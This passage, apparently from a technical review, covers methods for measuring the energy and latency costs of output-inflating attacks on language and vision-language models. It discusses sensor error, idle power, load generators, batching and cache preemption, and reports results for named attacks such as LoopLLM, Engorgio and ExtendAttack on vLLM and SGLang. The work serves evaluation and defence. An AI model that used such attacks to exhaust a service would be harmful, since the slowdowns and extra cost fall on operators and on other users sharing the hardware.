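In the verbose-images experiment, BLIP's baseline captions took 0.21 seconds on an A100, about as long as two sensor updates. The standard deviations that Gao and colleagues list were 20% of the average for caption length, 76% for time and 73% for energy. Sensor error is therefore a plausible reason why BLIP's energy multiplier exceeded its token multiplier. The error can't be purely random, because averaging over 1,000 photographs and three runs should have removed most random error. Averaging would not have removed the effect of a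 delay that affected every short run in the same direction.

### Whether to subtract idle power

Some experimenters subtract the power that the GPU draws when idle. In the invented example, subtracting 50 watts leaves 40 watts for 0.2 seconds (8 joules) in one run and 100 watts for 5 seconds (500 joules) in the other. This raises the multiplier from about 42 to 62.5 for the same two runs.

The reason is easier to see after splitting the multiplier into time and power:

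energy multiplier = time multiplier × (average power, adversarial ÷ average power, ordinary)

The time multiplier is 25 in both cases. The power ratio is 150/90, or 1.7, without subtraction and 100/40, or 2.5, with it. Subtraction raises the energy multiplier when the adversarial run draws more power on average than the ordinary one, lowers it when the adversarial run draws less, and makes no difference when the two draw the same.

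Total energy and energy after subtracting idle power are both valid measures. The total is the electricity the GPU used while it processed the request. Subtracting idle power gives the electricity the request added, assuming the GPU would otherwise have been idle. That assumption fails on a busy service, where the GPU would have been processing another request. The energy added by an attack can be measured there by comparing energy use for the same traffic with and without the attack.

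Subtraction also magnifies errors in the baseline. If the experimenter recorded 60 watts of idle power instead of 50, the multiplier would be 75 instead of the true 62.5. With single runs and the one-second average described above, the measured energies after subtraction would be 0.8 and 450 joules, a multiplier of about 560. Idle power also varies, because a GPU can drop to a lower performance state when idle, and a card with a model loaded may idle at a different power than an empty one.

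For these reasons, total energy is the better main figure. Readers can subtract the idle energy themselves if a paper also gives the idle power and both durations. Energy reported after subtraction, without the idle power, can't be compared with totals from other papers.

### Dividing energy by time

The simplest check on a published energy figure is to divide it by the run time, which gives the average power in watts, and compare the result with the GPU's power range. A value below idle power means that the measurement was incomplete or that the figure excludes idle power. A value above the power limit suggests a unit error, a wrong duration, or energy from more hardware than the paper describes.

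The Mistral results used earlier pass this check, at about 620 watts for the shorter output and 570 for the longer one. That is roughly 300 watts for each of the two GPUs, which is plausible under load.

The verbose-images results, which come from an A100, are harder to accept. They imply the following averages for the altered MS-COCO photographs.

| Model | Energy (J) | Time (s) | Implied power (W) |
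|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 406.65 | 5.13 | 79 |
| BLIP-2 | 321.59 | 7.97 | 40 |
| InstructBLIP | 316.06 | 6.15 | 51 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2,113.29 | 67.14 | 31 |

The ImageNet photographs give almost the same range, from 31 to 80 watts. Gao and colleagues also report that creating one altered image for BLIP-2 took 67,231 joules over 442 seconds, which averages 152 watts. Creating an altered image therefore drew nearly four times as much power as captioning it on the same type of card.

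Part of that difference is expected, because creating an image keeps the GPU busy with repeated forward and backward passes through the model, while captioning leaves it partly idle. Whether this fully explains the 31 watts depends on the card's idle power, which the paper doesn't give. Alternatively, the measuring code may have subtracted idle power or recorded only part of each run. The paper credits its measurement method to the original work on sponge examples and to NVML, without further detail, so the low figures remain unexplained. An idle reading from the same machine would narrow the possibilities.

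The uncertainty affects the absolute joules much more than the multipliers. If the code subtracted idle power of 40 watts (an invented value), adding it back would roughly double BLIP-2's energy for both kinds of photograph, but its multiplier would only change from 20.0 to 20.2. The multipliers for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 would also hardly change, because these models drew almost the same power in both runs. BLIP's would fall from 43 to 34. If the code instead missed the same share of the energy in every run, all four multipliers would be correct. It is therefore reasonable to use the paper's energy multipliers for the three larger models, but risky to estimate electricity costs from its joule figures.

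### GPU, server and data centre

NVML measures only the GPU card's energy use, including that of its memory. It excludes the energy used by the server's CPU, main memory and fans, and the energy lost in the server's power supply. It also excludes the data centre's overhead, which is expressed as its power usage effectiveness (PUE).

*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that measures several of these levels at once. It measures the GPUs through NVML or a related NVIDIA tool, and the processor and main memory through RAPL, Intel's energy reporting. For the whole server, it uses IPMI, a management interface built into many servers, or a metered power strip in the rack. The readings share one clock, so an experimenter can align them. The whole-server reading already includes the GPUs, so adding the two would count the GPUs twice. Niu and colleagues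 report that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy and fans for only a few percent.

The invented example shows how the boundary changes the multiplier. Suppose the rest of the server draws a constant 100 watts and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2.

| What the measurement includes | Ordinary caption (J) | Adversarial caption (J) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, idle power subtracted | 8 | 500 | 62.5 |
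| GPU, total | 18 | 750 | 41.7 |
| Whole server | 38 | 1,250 | 32.9 |
| Data centre | 45.6 | 1,500 | 32.9 |

Equipment that draws constant power adds energy in proportion to time, so it moves the energy multiplier closer to the time multiplier, which is 25 here. Applying a PUE scales the energy of both runs by the same factor, so it doesn't change the multiplier. Subtracting the whole server's idle power of 150 watts would bring the multiplier back to 62.5, because it removes the constant 100 watts from both runs.

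Treating overhead as constant seems to be a fair approximation for at least some machines. Yang and Armour measured two systems that combine the processor and the GPU in one package. The components not covered by the GPU measurement drew about 77 watts on the GH200 and 34 watts on the GB10, a small desktop machine, almost regardless of the workload. Total energy was therefore 1.125 times the GPU's on the GH200 and 1.69 times on the GB10. These figures come from heavily loaded machines. A GPU handling one request draws less power, so the same 77 watts would be a larger share of the total.

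Comparisons between machines can depend entirely on which components are measured. For the same models, the GB10 used 0.61 times the energy of an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, when only the GPU is counted, but 1.03 times as much when the whole package is counted. The GPU-only comparison is unfair because the card's figure includes its memory and the GB10's doesn't.

Software labels for power readings are sometimes misleading about which hardware is measured. On the GH200, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" option covered the GPU, the CPU and apparently the CPU's memory, while the "average" option covered only the GPU. If the baseline were measured with one option and the attack with the other, the resulting multiplier would compare different sets of hardware.

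Yang and Armour cite Google's measurements of a large commercial service, where serving requests used about 1.7 times as much energy in total as the active AI processors alone. This factor can convert between processor energy and total energy for an average prompt on Google's system, but it may not hold for an attack's requests, because an attack changes the mix of power and time.

### What the tools do and don't solve

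TokenPowerBench also labels each power reading as prefill or decode, depending on what the model was doing at that moment. The labels help estimate how much of a request's energy is fixed, but only if each phase lasts much longer than the sensor's update and averaging periods. The H100 GPUs that Niu and colleagues tested report a one-second average by default, so most of the energy from a 50-millisecond prefill would appear in readings labelled as decode. Measuring a series of requests limited to one output token gives a more reliable figure for prefill.

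ML.ENERGY Initiative's *Zeus* is a Python library for measuring and reducing the energy use of deep-learning programs. The experimenter opens a measurement window before the request and closes it afterwards. Python can continue before the GPU finishes its work, so a common mistake is to take the closing reading too early and miss the end of the run. Zeus can wait for the GPU to finish before taking that reading. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Zeus*, Zeus's developers extended this option to CPU work because JAX, a deep-learning library, also runs CPU work in the background.

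Neither tool can recover activity that the GPU's sensor didn't record, so short baseline runs still need to be repeated. When the absolute number of joules matters, an external meter is the best remedy. Yang and colleagues found that correcting the reported power with a straight line fitted to such a meter's readings reduced the remaining error to nearly zero. The correction applies only to the card they fitted it to, because even cards of the same model had different errors.

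## Measuring delay, alone and under shared load

A computer's clock can time a 0.2-second captioning run to within a millisecond, so short baselines are easier to measure accurately for latency than for GPU energy. Most latency errors come from starting or stopping the clock at the wrong moment, or from assuming that a delay measured on an idle machine will be the same on a busy one.

### Timing one request

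These steps time a request that has the machine to itself.

1. Fix the start and stop points. To measure what a customer experiences, start the clock when the client sends the last byte of the request, then record when the first token and the last token arrive. Gaikwad excludes empty tokens and protocol messages, which can arrive before any text. On the server, the clock starts when the request enters the queue, and each token counts when it leaves the model.

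2. Wait for the GPU to finish, as with energy readings. In PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, calling `torch.cuda.synchronize()` before each clock reading ensures this. Generating text usually forces the wait anyway, because the software must read each token to check for the end of the output. An early reading is more likely when timing the vision encoder or prefill separately.

3. Warm up. The first requests also pay for compiling code, allocating memory and opening connections. Gaikwad requires at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is more, and suggests checking that the latency of repeated test requests then varies by less than 10%. With BLIP-2's nine-token captions, 10,000 tokens would take more than 1,100 pictures.

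4. Include image preparation, because the customer waits for it, and also record it separately. The original and altered pictures should have the same dimensions and file format. Experimenters often save altered pictures as PNG files, because JPEG compression can damage the perturbation. Comparing a large PNG with a small JPEG original would add upload and decoding time to the attack alone.

5. Account for the network. Running the client on the server removes most network delay. Otherwise, measure the round trip separately. A round trip of 0.1 seconds turns a comparison of 5 seconds with 0.2 into 5.1 with 0.3, which lowers the multiplier from 25 to 17. If some timestamps come from the client and others from the server, Gaikwad requires their clocks to agree within 10 milliseconds.

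6. Repeat, alternating the two inputs under the same decoding rule, with prefix caching off. The decoding rule can affect speed as well as length. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, report that the same hardware produced 6,767 tokens per second at a temperature of 0 and 5,573 at 0.7.

### Why a load generator shouldn't wait for replies

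Measuring the delay for co-located users requires a load test. A program called a load generator sends a stream of ordinary requests, and the experimenter adds adversarial ones. A closed-loop generator keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one only when a reply comes back. An open-loop generator sends requests at scheduled times, whether or not earlier replies have arrived.

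Closed-loop load generators can hide delay. Suppose a client plans to send one request per second for 100 seconds. The server normally answers in 0.2 seconds, but it freezes for 20 seconds in the middle of the test and then answers all the held requests at once.

| | Client waits for each reply | Client keeps to its schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 80 | 100 |
| Requests that the freeze delayed | 1 | 20 |
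| Median latency | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Mean latency | 0.45 s | 2.3 s |
| 95th percentile (P95) | 0.2 s | 15.2 s |

The waiting client sent nothing during most of the freeze, so it recorded one bad result instead of twenty. Engineers call this error coordinated omission. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) credits Gil Tene with first publicising it and gives a similar example, in which 4% of requests take 250 milliseconds but a closed-loop generator reports a P95 of 1 millisecond. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends measuring each delay from the time the client planned to send the request. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (2026) describes an open-loop generator built to avoid this error, so that its measurements include the whole wait in the queue.

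*LLMRunner* (2026) describes a closed-loop test in which each simulated user waits for a reply, pauses as if to read it and type, and then sends the next message. This models one person's conversation well. On a public service, however, new users keep arriving even when others are waiting, so an open-loop test better models co-located users during an attack. A test can also combine the two by starting conversations at planned times and having each user wait for replies within a conversation.

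The planned times should be unevenly spaced. In a Poisson process, requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, so they sometimes cluster. At an average of two per second, about one second in twenty has five or more requests. Gaikwad requires load generators to support Poisson arrivals and recommends that they support bursty arrivals too, because real traffic has peaks.

A slow load generator can add false latency to the measurements. Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested several generators against a simulated server that returned tokens almost instantly, so any recorded delay came from the client. At a target of 1,000 requests per second, two common tools that run as a single Python process reached only 146 and 443. Single-process tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of false latency, compared with 0.63 milliseconds for their own tool, which divides the work among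 several processes.

This matters for attacks because a client has to process every token it receives. If an attack increases the number of tokens arriving per second, it can overload the client, and the resulting delay looks like harm to the server. This is unlikely in a test on one GPU, because sixteen simultaneous requests at 30 milliseconds per token produce only about 530 output tokens per second, while the slower tool was still receiving about 29,000. For a large cluster, the experimenter should compare the actual sending rate with the planned one and the client's timestamps with the server's.

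### Adapting the IETF draft to an attack

Gaikwad's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets out a full load test. The requirements described here come from revision 00, but the IETF archive now has a revision 01. Gaikwad's companion draft of August 2026, *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, applies the procedures to particular kinds of system.

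The draft requires open-loop load for plotting latency against throughput, with at least ten load levels from 10% of estimated capacity to saturation. Each level runs for at least 60 seconds, and the tester discards the first 10% and checks that the queue isn't growing. For the time to first token (TTFT), the report gives the number of requests, the mean, minimum and maximum, and the 50th, 90th, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

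Gaikwad's draft leaves adversarial inputs out of scope, but two of its tests come close to measuring an attack. In the fairness test, short requests share the machine with long ones whose outputs run from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The draft suggests a mix of 80% short and 20% long requests, run for at least 300 seconds at 70% to 90% of saturation. The tester divides each group's time to first token in the mix by its time to first token when run alone at the same total load. The memory-pressure test runs up to 150% of the requests that the system can handle at once, and counts preemptions and the tokens lost to them.

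To adapt the fairness test, the experimenter should send the same ordinary requests at the same planned times in three runs:

- the ordinary traffic alone,
- the ordinary traffic with adversarial requests added,
- the ordinary traffic with an equal number of extra ordinary requests added.

Comparing the attacked run with the run of ordinary traffic alone gives the total harm to co-located users. Any additional traffic causes some delay, so a second comparison, with the run that has extra ordinary requests, shows how much of that harm comes from the long outputs.

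In their test of attack intensity, Wang and colleagues kept the total request rate constant while raising the malicious share, so malicious requests replaced ordinary ones. When 75% of requests are malicious, such a test has only a quarter of its original ordinary traffic, and ordinary users compete less with one another. The result can therefore understate the harm from an attack that adds to normal traffic.

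The percentiles should cover only the ordinary requests, including those that time out. Leaving out timeouts would remove the longest waits, just when an attack is working best. A request that a client abandons after 60 seconds should count as a wait of at least 60 seconds.

Chandrasekar and Kramberger propose another metric, end-to-end latency divided by the number of output tokens. It works for co-located users because it includes queueing time, but it is misleading for the attacker's own requests. If a request waits 10 seconds and then takes 30 milliseconds per token, a 50-token answer averages 230 milliseconds per token and a 400-token answer averages 55, so the longer answer looks about four times as fast.

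### Static and continuous batching

How much a long request delays other users depends first on how the serving software groups requests. Suppose 15 ordinary requests need 100 output tokens each and one adversarial request needs 1,000. Assume also that each token takes 30 milliseconds regardless of how many requests are running, and that prefill takes no time.

Static batching processes the group together until the longest request ends. The ordinary answers are complete after 3 seconds, but the software returns all sixteen when the batch ends at 30 seconds. If the software streams the answers, users can read theirs as the tokens appear, but the next batch still can't start until this one ends.

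Under continuous batching, each ordinary request leaves the batch when it finishes, after about 3 seconds, and a waiting request takes its place. The adversarial request still takes 30 seconds.

| Over 30 seconds, with a queue of ordinary requests | Static batching | Continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an ordinary request in the group finishes | 30 s | 3 s |
| Ordinary requests completed | 15 | 150 |
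| Ordinary requests completed without the attack | 160 | 160 |

The single long request reduces the operator's ordinary capacity by 91% under static batching and by 6% under continuous batching. A latency multiplier for users sharing the same hardware is therefore meaningless unless it is reported with the batching method. The figure for static batching also depends on which other requests the software puts in the same batch.

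Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an adversarial request can delay another user under continuous batching. On a stable system with spare memory, the request increases the other user's expected TTFT by at most its own prefill time divided by the number of places in the batch. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is about 6 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the adversarial output.

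Long outputs can make the system unstable. The average number of requests running at once equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average running time. If one 3-second ordinary request and one 30-second adversarial request arrive every second, they need 33 places on average. A batch with 16 places can't keep up, so the queue grows for as long as the attack continues. At a tenth of that rate, the same half-malicious mix needs only 3.3 places and delays hardly anyone. A result such as "50% malicious requests caused no delay" therefore needs to include the arrival rate.

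### A small effect and a large one from the same attack

Chen and colleagues assume that longer outputs raise latency and reduce throughput on a shared service. Wang and colleagues tested part of this assumption with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with a batch size of 16 on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. The adversarial requests came from LoopLLM, the repetition attack by Li and colleagues.

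When 50% to 75% of requests were malicious, ordinary users' time to first token (TTFT) rose by 3% to 5.7%. Their time per output token (TPOT) rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. The February 2026 version of the paper gave 3% to 5.7% as the increase in overall latency, but also described a rise from 7 to 8 seconds, which is 14%. The revised version drops the figures in seconds and applies the percentages to TTFT.

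The rise in TTFT may just be noise. In other tests by the same researchers, users' mean TTFT was up to 20% lower during an attack than without one. An attack is unlikely to speed up a service, so that drop probably comes from variation between runs or from something like prefix caching.

The paper's main experiment gives quite different results. Ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a collection of short instructions, and arrived as a Poisson process. Besides LoopLLM, Wang and colleagues tested Engorgio, which uses optimised prompts to delay the end-of-sequence token, and ExtendAttack, which makes a model work through many trivial decoding puzzles before answering. The figures below are averages over five runs and cover ordinary users only. The last column, calculated from the mean TTFT and TPOT, is the approximate wait for a complete 100-token answer.

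| Model | Attack | Mean TTFT (s) | P99 TTFT (s) | Mean TPOT (ms) | Preemptions | 100-token answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.15 | 0.27 | 35 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.24 | 48 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoopLLM | 1.80 | 58.05 | 114 | 1,104 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 11.90 | 80 | 538 | 8.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | None | 0.13 | 0.21 | 68 | 0 | 6.9 |
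| Gemma3-12B | Engorgio | 0.13 | 0.20 | 68 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | LoopLLM | 3.46 | 36.83 | 126 | 3,414 | 15.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | ExtendAttack | 10.55 | 52.71 | 164 | 3,179 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 0.08 | 0.14 | 38 | 0 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Engorgio | 0.10 | 0.14 | 49 | 0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | LoopLLM | 1.07 | 0.56 | 57 | 89 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ExtendAttack | 13.29 | 220.58 | 189 | 773 | 32.0 |

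LoopLLM barely affected TTFT on Qwen3-8B in the first test, but here it multiplies TTFT by 12. The paper's claim that existing attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving software is therefore broader than its data support.

TTFT alone can also understate or overstate the slowdown. On Qwen3-8B, Engorgio barely changes TTFT but raises TPOT from 35 to 48 milliseconds, so a 100-token answer takes 36% longer. On Gemma3-12B, ExtendAttack multiplies mean TTFT by about 80, from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds, but the complete answer takes only 3.9 times as long. The factor of 80 is large partly because TTFT is normally very short.

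Even P99 can miss severe delays. LoopLLM gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill a P99 of 0.56 seconds and a mean of 1.07 seconds. For the mean to be that far above P99, the slowest 1% of requests must have waited at least 50 seconds on average. Reporting the maximum alongside the percentiles would reveal such delays.

### Full memory and preemption

Preemptions, which occur when the KV caches of the running requests fill the GPU's memory, explain most of the difference. In the main experiment, time to first token (TTFT) stayed nearly flat whenever there were no preemptions and rose whenever they occurred.

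vLLM then evicts a running request, usually the one it admitted most recently, and puts it at the front of the queue. Current versions discard its cache, so the GPU must later process the prompt and all the tokens generated so far again. The work can grow with the square of the request's length. The evicted user has already seen the first token, so this delay shows up in TPOT or as a long pause between tokens.

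New arrivals wait longer for their first token, which raises their TTFT. vLLM normally admits requests in order of arrival. If the next request doesn't fit in the free memory, every request behind it waits too, including short ones that would fit. This can happen even when the GPU has spare computing capacity.

A rough calculation shows why the first test could have missed this. For each token, Qwen3-8B stores keys and values in 36 layers, with 8 attention heads per layer and 128 two-byte numbers per head:

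2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token

Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of the GPU's 48 GB. The model's weights take about 16 GB and working memory takes some more, which leaves roughly 25 GB for the cache, enough for about 170,000 tokens. If the batch size of 16 limited the number of running requests, they would have to average more than 10,000 tokens each to fill the cache. With 200 requests running, an average of 850 tokens would fill it.

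Before memory fills, a growing cache already slows everyone down slightly. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by timing the GPU's individual operations. The attention step took longer as the cache grew, while steps limited by computation didn't change. They express the time per step as

time per step ≈ cache data read / memory bandwidth + a constant

The L40S can read at most 864 GB per second. If Engorgio's whole 13-millisecond increase on Qwen3-8B came from reading a larger cache, the cache grew by at most about 78,000 tokens. That is less than half the estimated room, which is consistent with there being no preemptions.

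Engorgio's flat TTFT is also weak evidence that long outputs are harmless, because its requests seem to have produced little text. Its 4,613 requests on Qwen3-8B cost $1.18 in total, which buys at most about 170 output tokens per request at the paper's example price of $1.50 per million. LoopLLM's requests each cost about ten times as much, and that ratio doesn't depend on the assumed price.

Preemptions show that memory ran out, but more preemptions don't necessarily mean longer delays. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM caused slightly more preemptions than ExtendAttack but raised time to first token (TTFT) only a third as much.

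The test must also run long enough for memory to fill. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on tuning serving software, warns that preemption never occurs before then and calls the early results "honeymoon numbers". If 100 running requests each add a token every 50 milliseconds, they take 85 seconds to fill an empty cache of 170,000 tokens. A 60-second test, the minimum Gaikwad allows for each load level, would end before the cache was full.

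### Length limits and other serving software

The attacks had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mean TTFT was 144 milliseconds without an attack and between 122 and 137 milliseconds with the three earlier attacks. LoopLLM caused 86 preemptions without raising mean TTFT, so a small amount of preemption doesn't always increase the average delay.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and to the model's tendency to end its answers early. The limit was presumably a test setting, because Meta designed Llama 3.1 for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. An operator who raised the limit might see more delay. Wang and colleagues also call the increase in TPOT minimal, but LoopLLM raised it from 32 to 58 milliseconds, or 78%. A 100-token answer would take about 5.8 seconds instead of 3.3.

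The effect can be much larger with different serving software. With SGLang, another open-source program, LoopLLM raised TTFT on Gemma3-12B to 267 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds on vLLM. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because SGLang reserves memory for tokens that a request may generate, so it stops admitting new requests sooner. The two tests also used different numbers of adversarial requests, so the software may not account for the whole gap.

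Wang and colleagues also designed an attack on the scheduler. It generally delayed other users on vLLM more than the earlier attacks did, but it lost its effect when the model ran on eight GPUs.

### Which latency figures carry over to a shared machine

The number of tokens an adversarial input produces on an idle machine is normally the same on a shared service, if the service uses the same decoding rule and length cap and doesn't cut off slow requests. Time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT) measured on an idle machine are best treated as the lowest values a user of the same system is likely to see.

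The sender's latency multiplier stays fairly close to its idle-machine value while the shared machine has free places and memory, because slower token generation affects ordinary and adversarial requests alike. It falls once requests have to queue, because queueing adds the same time to both, so it can be lowest when the service as a whole is slowest. For example, if an ordinary request generates 50 tokens and an adversarial one 400, at 30 milliseconds per token, the waits on an idle machine are 1.5 and 12 seconds, a multiplier of 8. If both requests first queue for 10 seconds and each token then takes 60 milliseconds, the waits are 13 and 34 seconds, a multiplier of 2.6.

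Tests on an otherwise idle machine can't show how much an attack delays co-located users, because no other users share the machine. Multiplying those users' usual waiting time by the attack's token multiplier would give the wrong answer in both of Wang and colleagues' tests. It would greatly overstate the harm when memory is free and could understate it when memory is full.

Measurements on an idle system can still help estimate whether memory will fill under load. The average number of cached tokens equals the arrival rate multiplied by the token-seconds each request occupies, as defined earlier. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens, generation takes 30 milliseconds per token, and answers are 100 tokens long for ordinary requests and 1,000 for adversarial ones. An ordinary request then occupies about 450 token-seconds and an adversarial request about 18,000. Ten ordinary requests per second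 keep about 4,500 tokens in the cache, and each adversarial request per second adds another 18,000. A cache with room for 170,000 tokens would therefore fill at about nine adversarial requests per second.

The real threshold is lower than the estimate, because tokens take longer to generate as more requests share the GPU, so each request holds its memory for longer. An operator can use the estimate to choose the loads for a test, starting well below the predicted threshold and continuing past it. The delay past the threshold depends on how the software queues and evicts requests, so only the load test can measure it.

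## How batching, serving software and hardware change the energy multiplier

A busy server makes each user wait longer for a token but uses less energy per token. Yang and Armour tested seven configurations of open models on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Handling one request at a time used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as running the server at full load, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. It cut throughput by a factor of 11 but power by a factor of only 1.5. Readers therefore need to know the load during both measurements to interpret an energy multiplier.

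### Why sharing a decode step saves energy

In each decode step, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once, and every running request gets a token out of that one reading. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, found that the energy of a step with m requests fits a simple formula:

energy of a step = a + m × e

The shared energy a goes mostly on reading the weights. Each request adds its own energy e, for its arithmetic and for reading its KV cache. The step produces m tokens, so

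energy per token = a / m + e

On an H100 running Qwen2.5-7B with 512-token prompts, a step used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256. Each extra request therefore added about 0.025 joules, and energy per token fell from 2.66 to 0.036 joules, a factor of 74.

The gain fades once a/m is small compared with e. With long contexts this happens at smaller batch sizes, because the GPU has to read each request's cache separately. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured an NVIDIA B300 running the small model Qwen3-1.7B with contexts of about 16,000 tokens. Their company is designing a competing chip, but they took the GPU figures from real runs. Going from one user to sixteen cut energy per token from 0.99 to 0.35 joules and tripled the time between tokens. Each added user raised the energy of a step by about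 0.30 joules, so on this trend adding users could not bring the energy per token below about 0.30 joules.

The gain can end earlier if memory fills up, because the server then can't run more requests together. When Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens, energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 tokens of output and the last. The number of running requests fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting value, while GPU power stayed at 78% to 94%. An attack that fills the cache can therefore raise the energy per token of ordinary requests too.

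Batching a few requests together saves less energy in mixture-of-experts models than in models without experts, because additional requests use additional experts. Luo and colleagues found that the shared energy of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 2.5 to 5.9 joules as the batch grew from one to eight requests per step, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no experts, rose by 4%.

### The Blackwell measurements

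A second study by much of the same group, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers a whole server under realistic traffic. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B under vLLM on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. They sent prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, at five rates.

| Requests per second | GPU power (W) | System power (W) | Output tokens per second | System energy per token (mJ) |
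|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 | 1,185 | 401 | 2,955 |
| 2 | 756 | 1,265 | 595 | 2,125 |
| 4 | 792 | 1,327 | 1,158 | 1,147 |
| 8 | 800 | 1,354 | 1,449 | 935 |
| 16 | 802 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 920 |

Energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2, almost entirely because the same power produced more tokens. The rest of the server drew between 509 and 573 watts throughout, so its energy use per token also fell as throughput rose.

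Doubling the rate from 8 to 16 requests per second added only 3% to the throughput. The server generated about 290 tokens per incoming request at 4 requests per second, but only 93 at 16. Unless the prompts at the higher rate happened to need much shorter answers, most requests were waiting in a queue. The last row therefore describes an overloaded server, which few operators would choose to run.

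The server in the first row was already running several requests at once. It produced 401 tokens per second, while requests run one at a time in separate tests on maths problems produced about 48, so at least eight must have been running together. In those tests, each token took about 29.8 joules, 32 times as much as on the server at 16 requests per second.

### The same attack at different loads

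The next calculation applies the Blackwell figures to two invented answer lengths, 100 tokens for the ordinary answer and 1,000 for the adversarial one. It assumes that every output token uses the average energy per token at its load.

| Load during the baseline (requests per second) | Load during the attack (requests per second) | Baseline energy (J) | Attack energy (J) | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
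| 1 | 1 | 296 | 2,955 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 92 | 920 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 | 92 | 2,955 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 296 | 920 | 3.1 |

If an attack increases energy use tenfold, the measured multiplier is 10 when the attack and the baseline run under the same load, but it can come out as 32 or 3 when the loads differ. Measuring the attack as a lone request and the baseline on the busiest server would give a multiplier of about 320.

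Sending both kinds of input at the same request rate doesn't prevent the error. Suppose one run sends an ordinary request every second and another sends an adversarial request every second, which produces ten times the output. The second run requires 4,010 tokens per second, but the server can produce only about 1,500. This saturates the server, so the energy per token falls to about 0.92 joules and the multiplier comes out near 3. A better design holds the number of running requests constant, or adds a few adversarial requests to a fixed stream of ordinary ones.

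Luo and colleagues ran the same maths problems with the model's extended reasoning on and off, sending one request at a time so that the load stayed constant. On competition problems, reasoning multiplied the tokens by 1.754 and the energy by 1.758, so energy use rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of tokens.

Their prompts were short and their answers ran to thousands of tokens. With longer prompts and short answers, the multiplier depends on the load even if both inputs share it. Prefill already keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, so batching saves much less on the prompt than on the output. The H100 measurements of Qwen2.5-7B imply roughly 17 joules for the prefill of 1,000 tokens. Combining that with the step formula gives these approximate results for an eightfold inflation, from 50 tokens to 400:

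| Requests sharing each step | Ordinary request (J) | Adversarial request (J) | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1,079 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 26 | 93 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 19 | 31 | 1.7 |

This too is a calculation, and it ignores the growth of the cache. For any picture or document that takes up many input tokens, a laboratory test of one request at a time should generally overstate the energy multiplier that the same input would have on a busy service, unless the output is long enough for its growing cache to reverse the effect.

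### Average and marginal energy

As the load on the Blackwell server rose from 1 to 16 requests per second, its power rose by 190 watts and its output by 1,093 tokens per second, so the marginal energy was about 0.17 joules per extra token. The average energy per token over the same range was 0.92 to 2.96 joules. The marginal figure implies that an attack adding 900 tokens would use about 160 more joules, while the average implies between 830 and 2,660.

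The gap exists because the server already draws most of its power to handle ordinary traffic. The marginal figure of 0.17 joules is only a rough value, since calculating it between neighbouring rows of the table gives results from 0.09 to 0.47. It can also be far too low on a quiet machine. If an adversarial request keeps a GPU decoding after all other requests have finished, that request is responsible for every remaining step. On the H100, each token then takes about 2.65 joules, minus what the GPU would have drawn while idle, instead of 0.025.

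Marginal energy measures how much the attack added to the electricity bill of machines that would have been running anyway. An operator can measure it directly by replaying the same traffic with and without the attack. Average energy is appropriate for dividing a whole bill among customers, or for estimating long-run costs when sustained extra demand makes the operator add machines. The choice hardly affects the multiplier if the experimenter applies one rate to both inputs, since 174 joules divided by 17.4 is still 10. However, it changes the number of joules by a factor of 5 to 17, and a ratio that mixed the two rates would be meaningless.

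On a full server, marginal energy leaves out most of the harm an attack does. At 16 requests per second, the Blackwell machine was producing about as many tokens as it could, so an attack's 900 extra tokens would displace nine ordinary answers of 100 tokens each while barely changing the machine's electricity use. Serving those nine answers on another machine at the same load would take about 830 joules, the same as the average energy for 900 tokens, plus the use of that machine.

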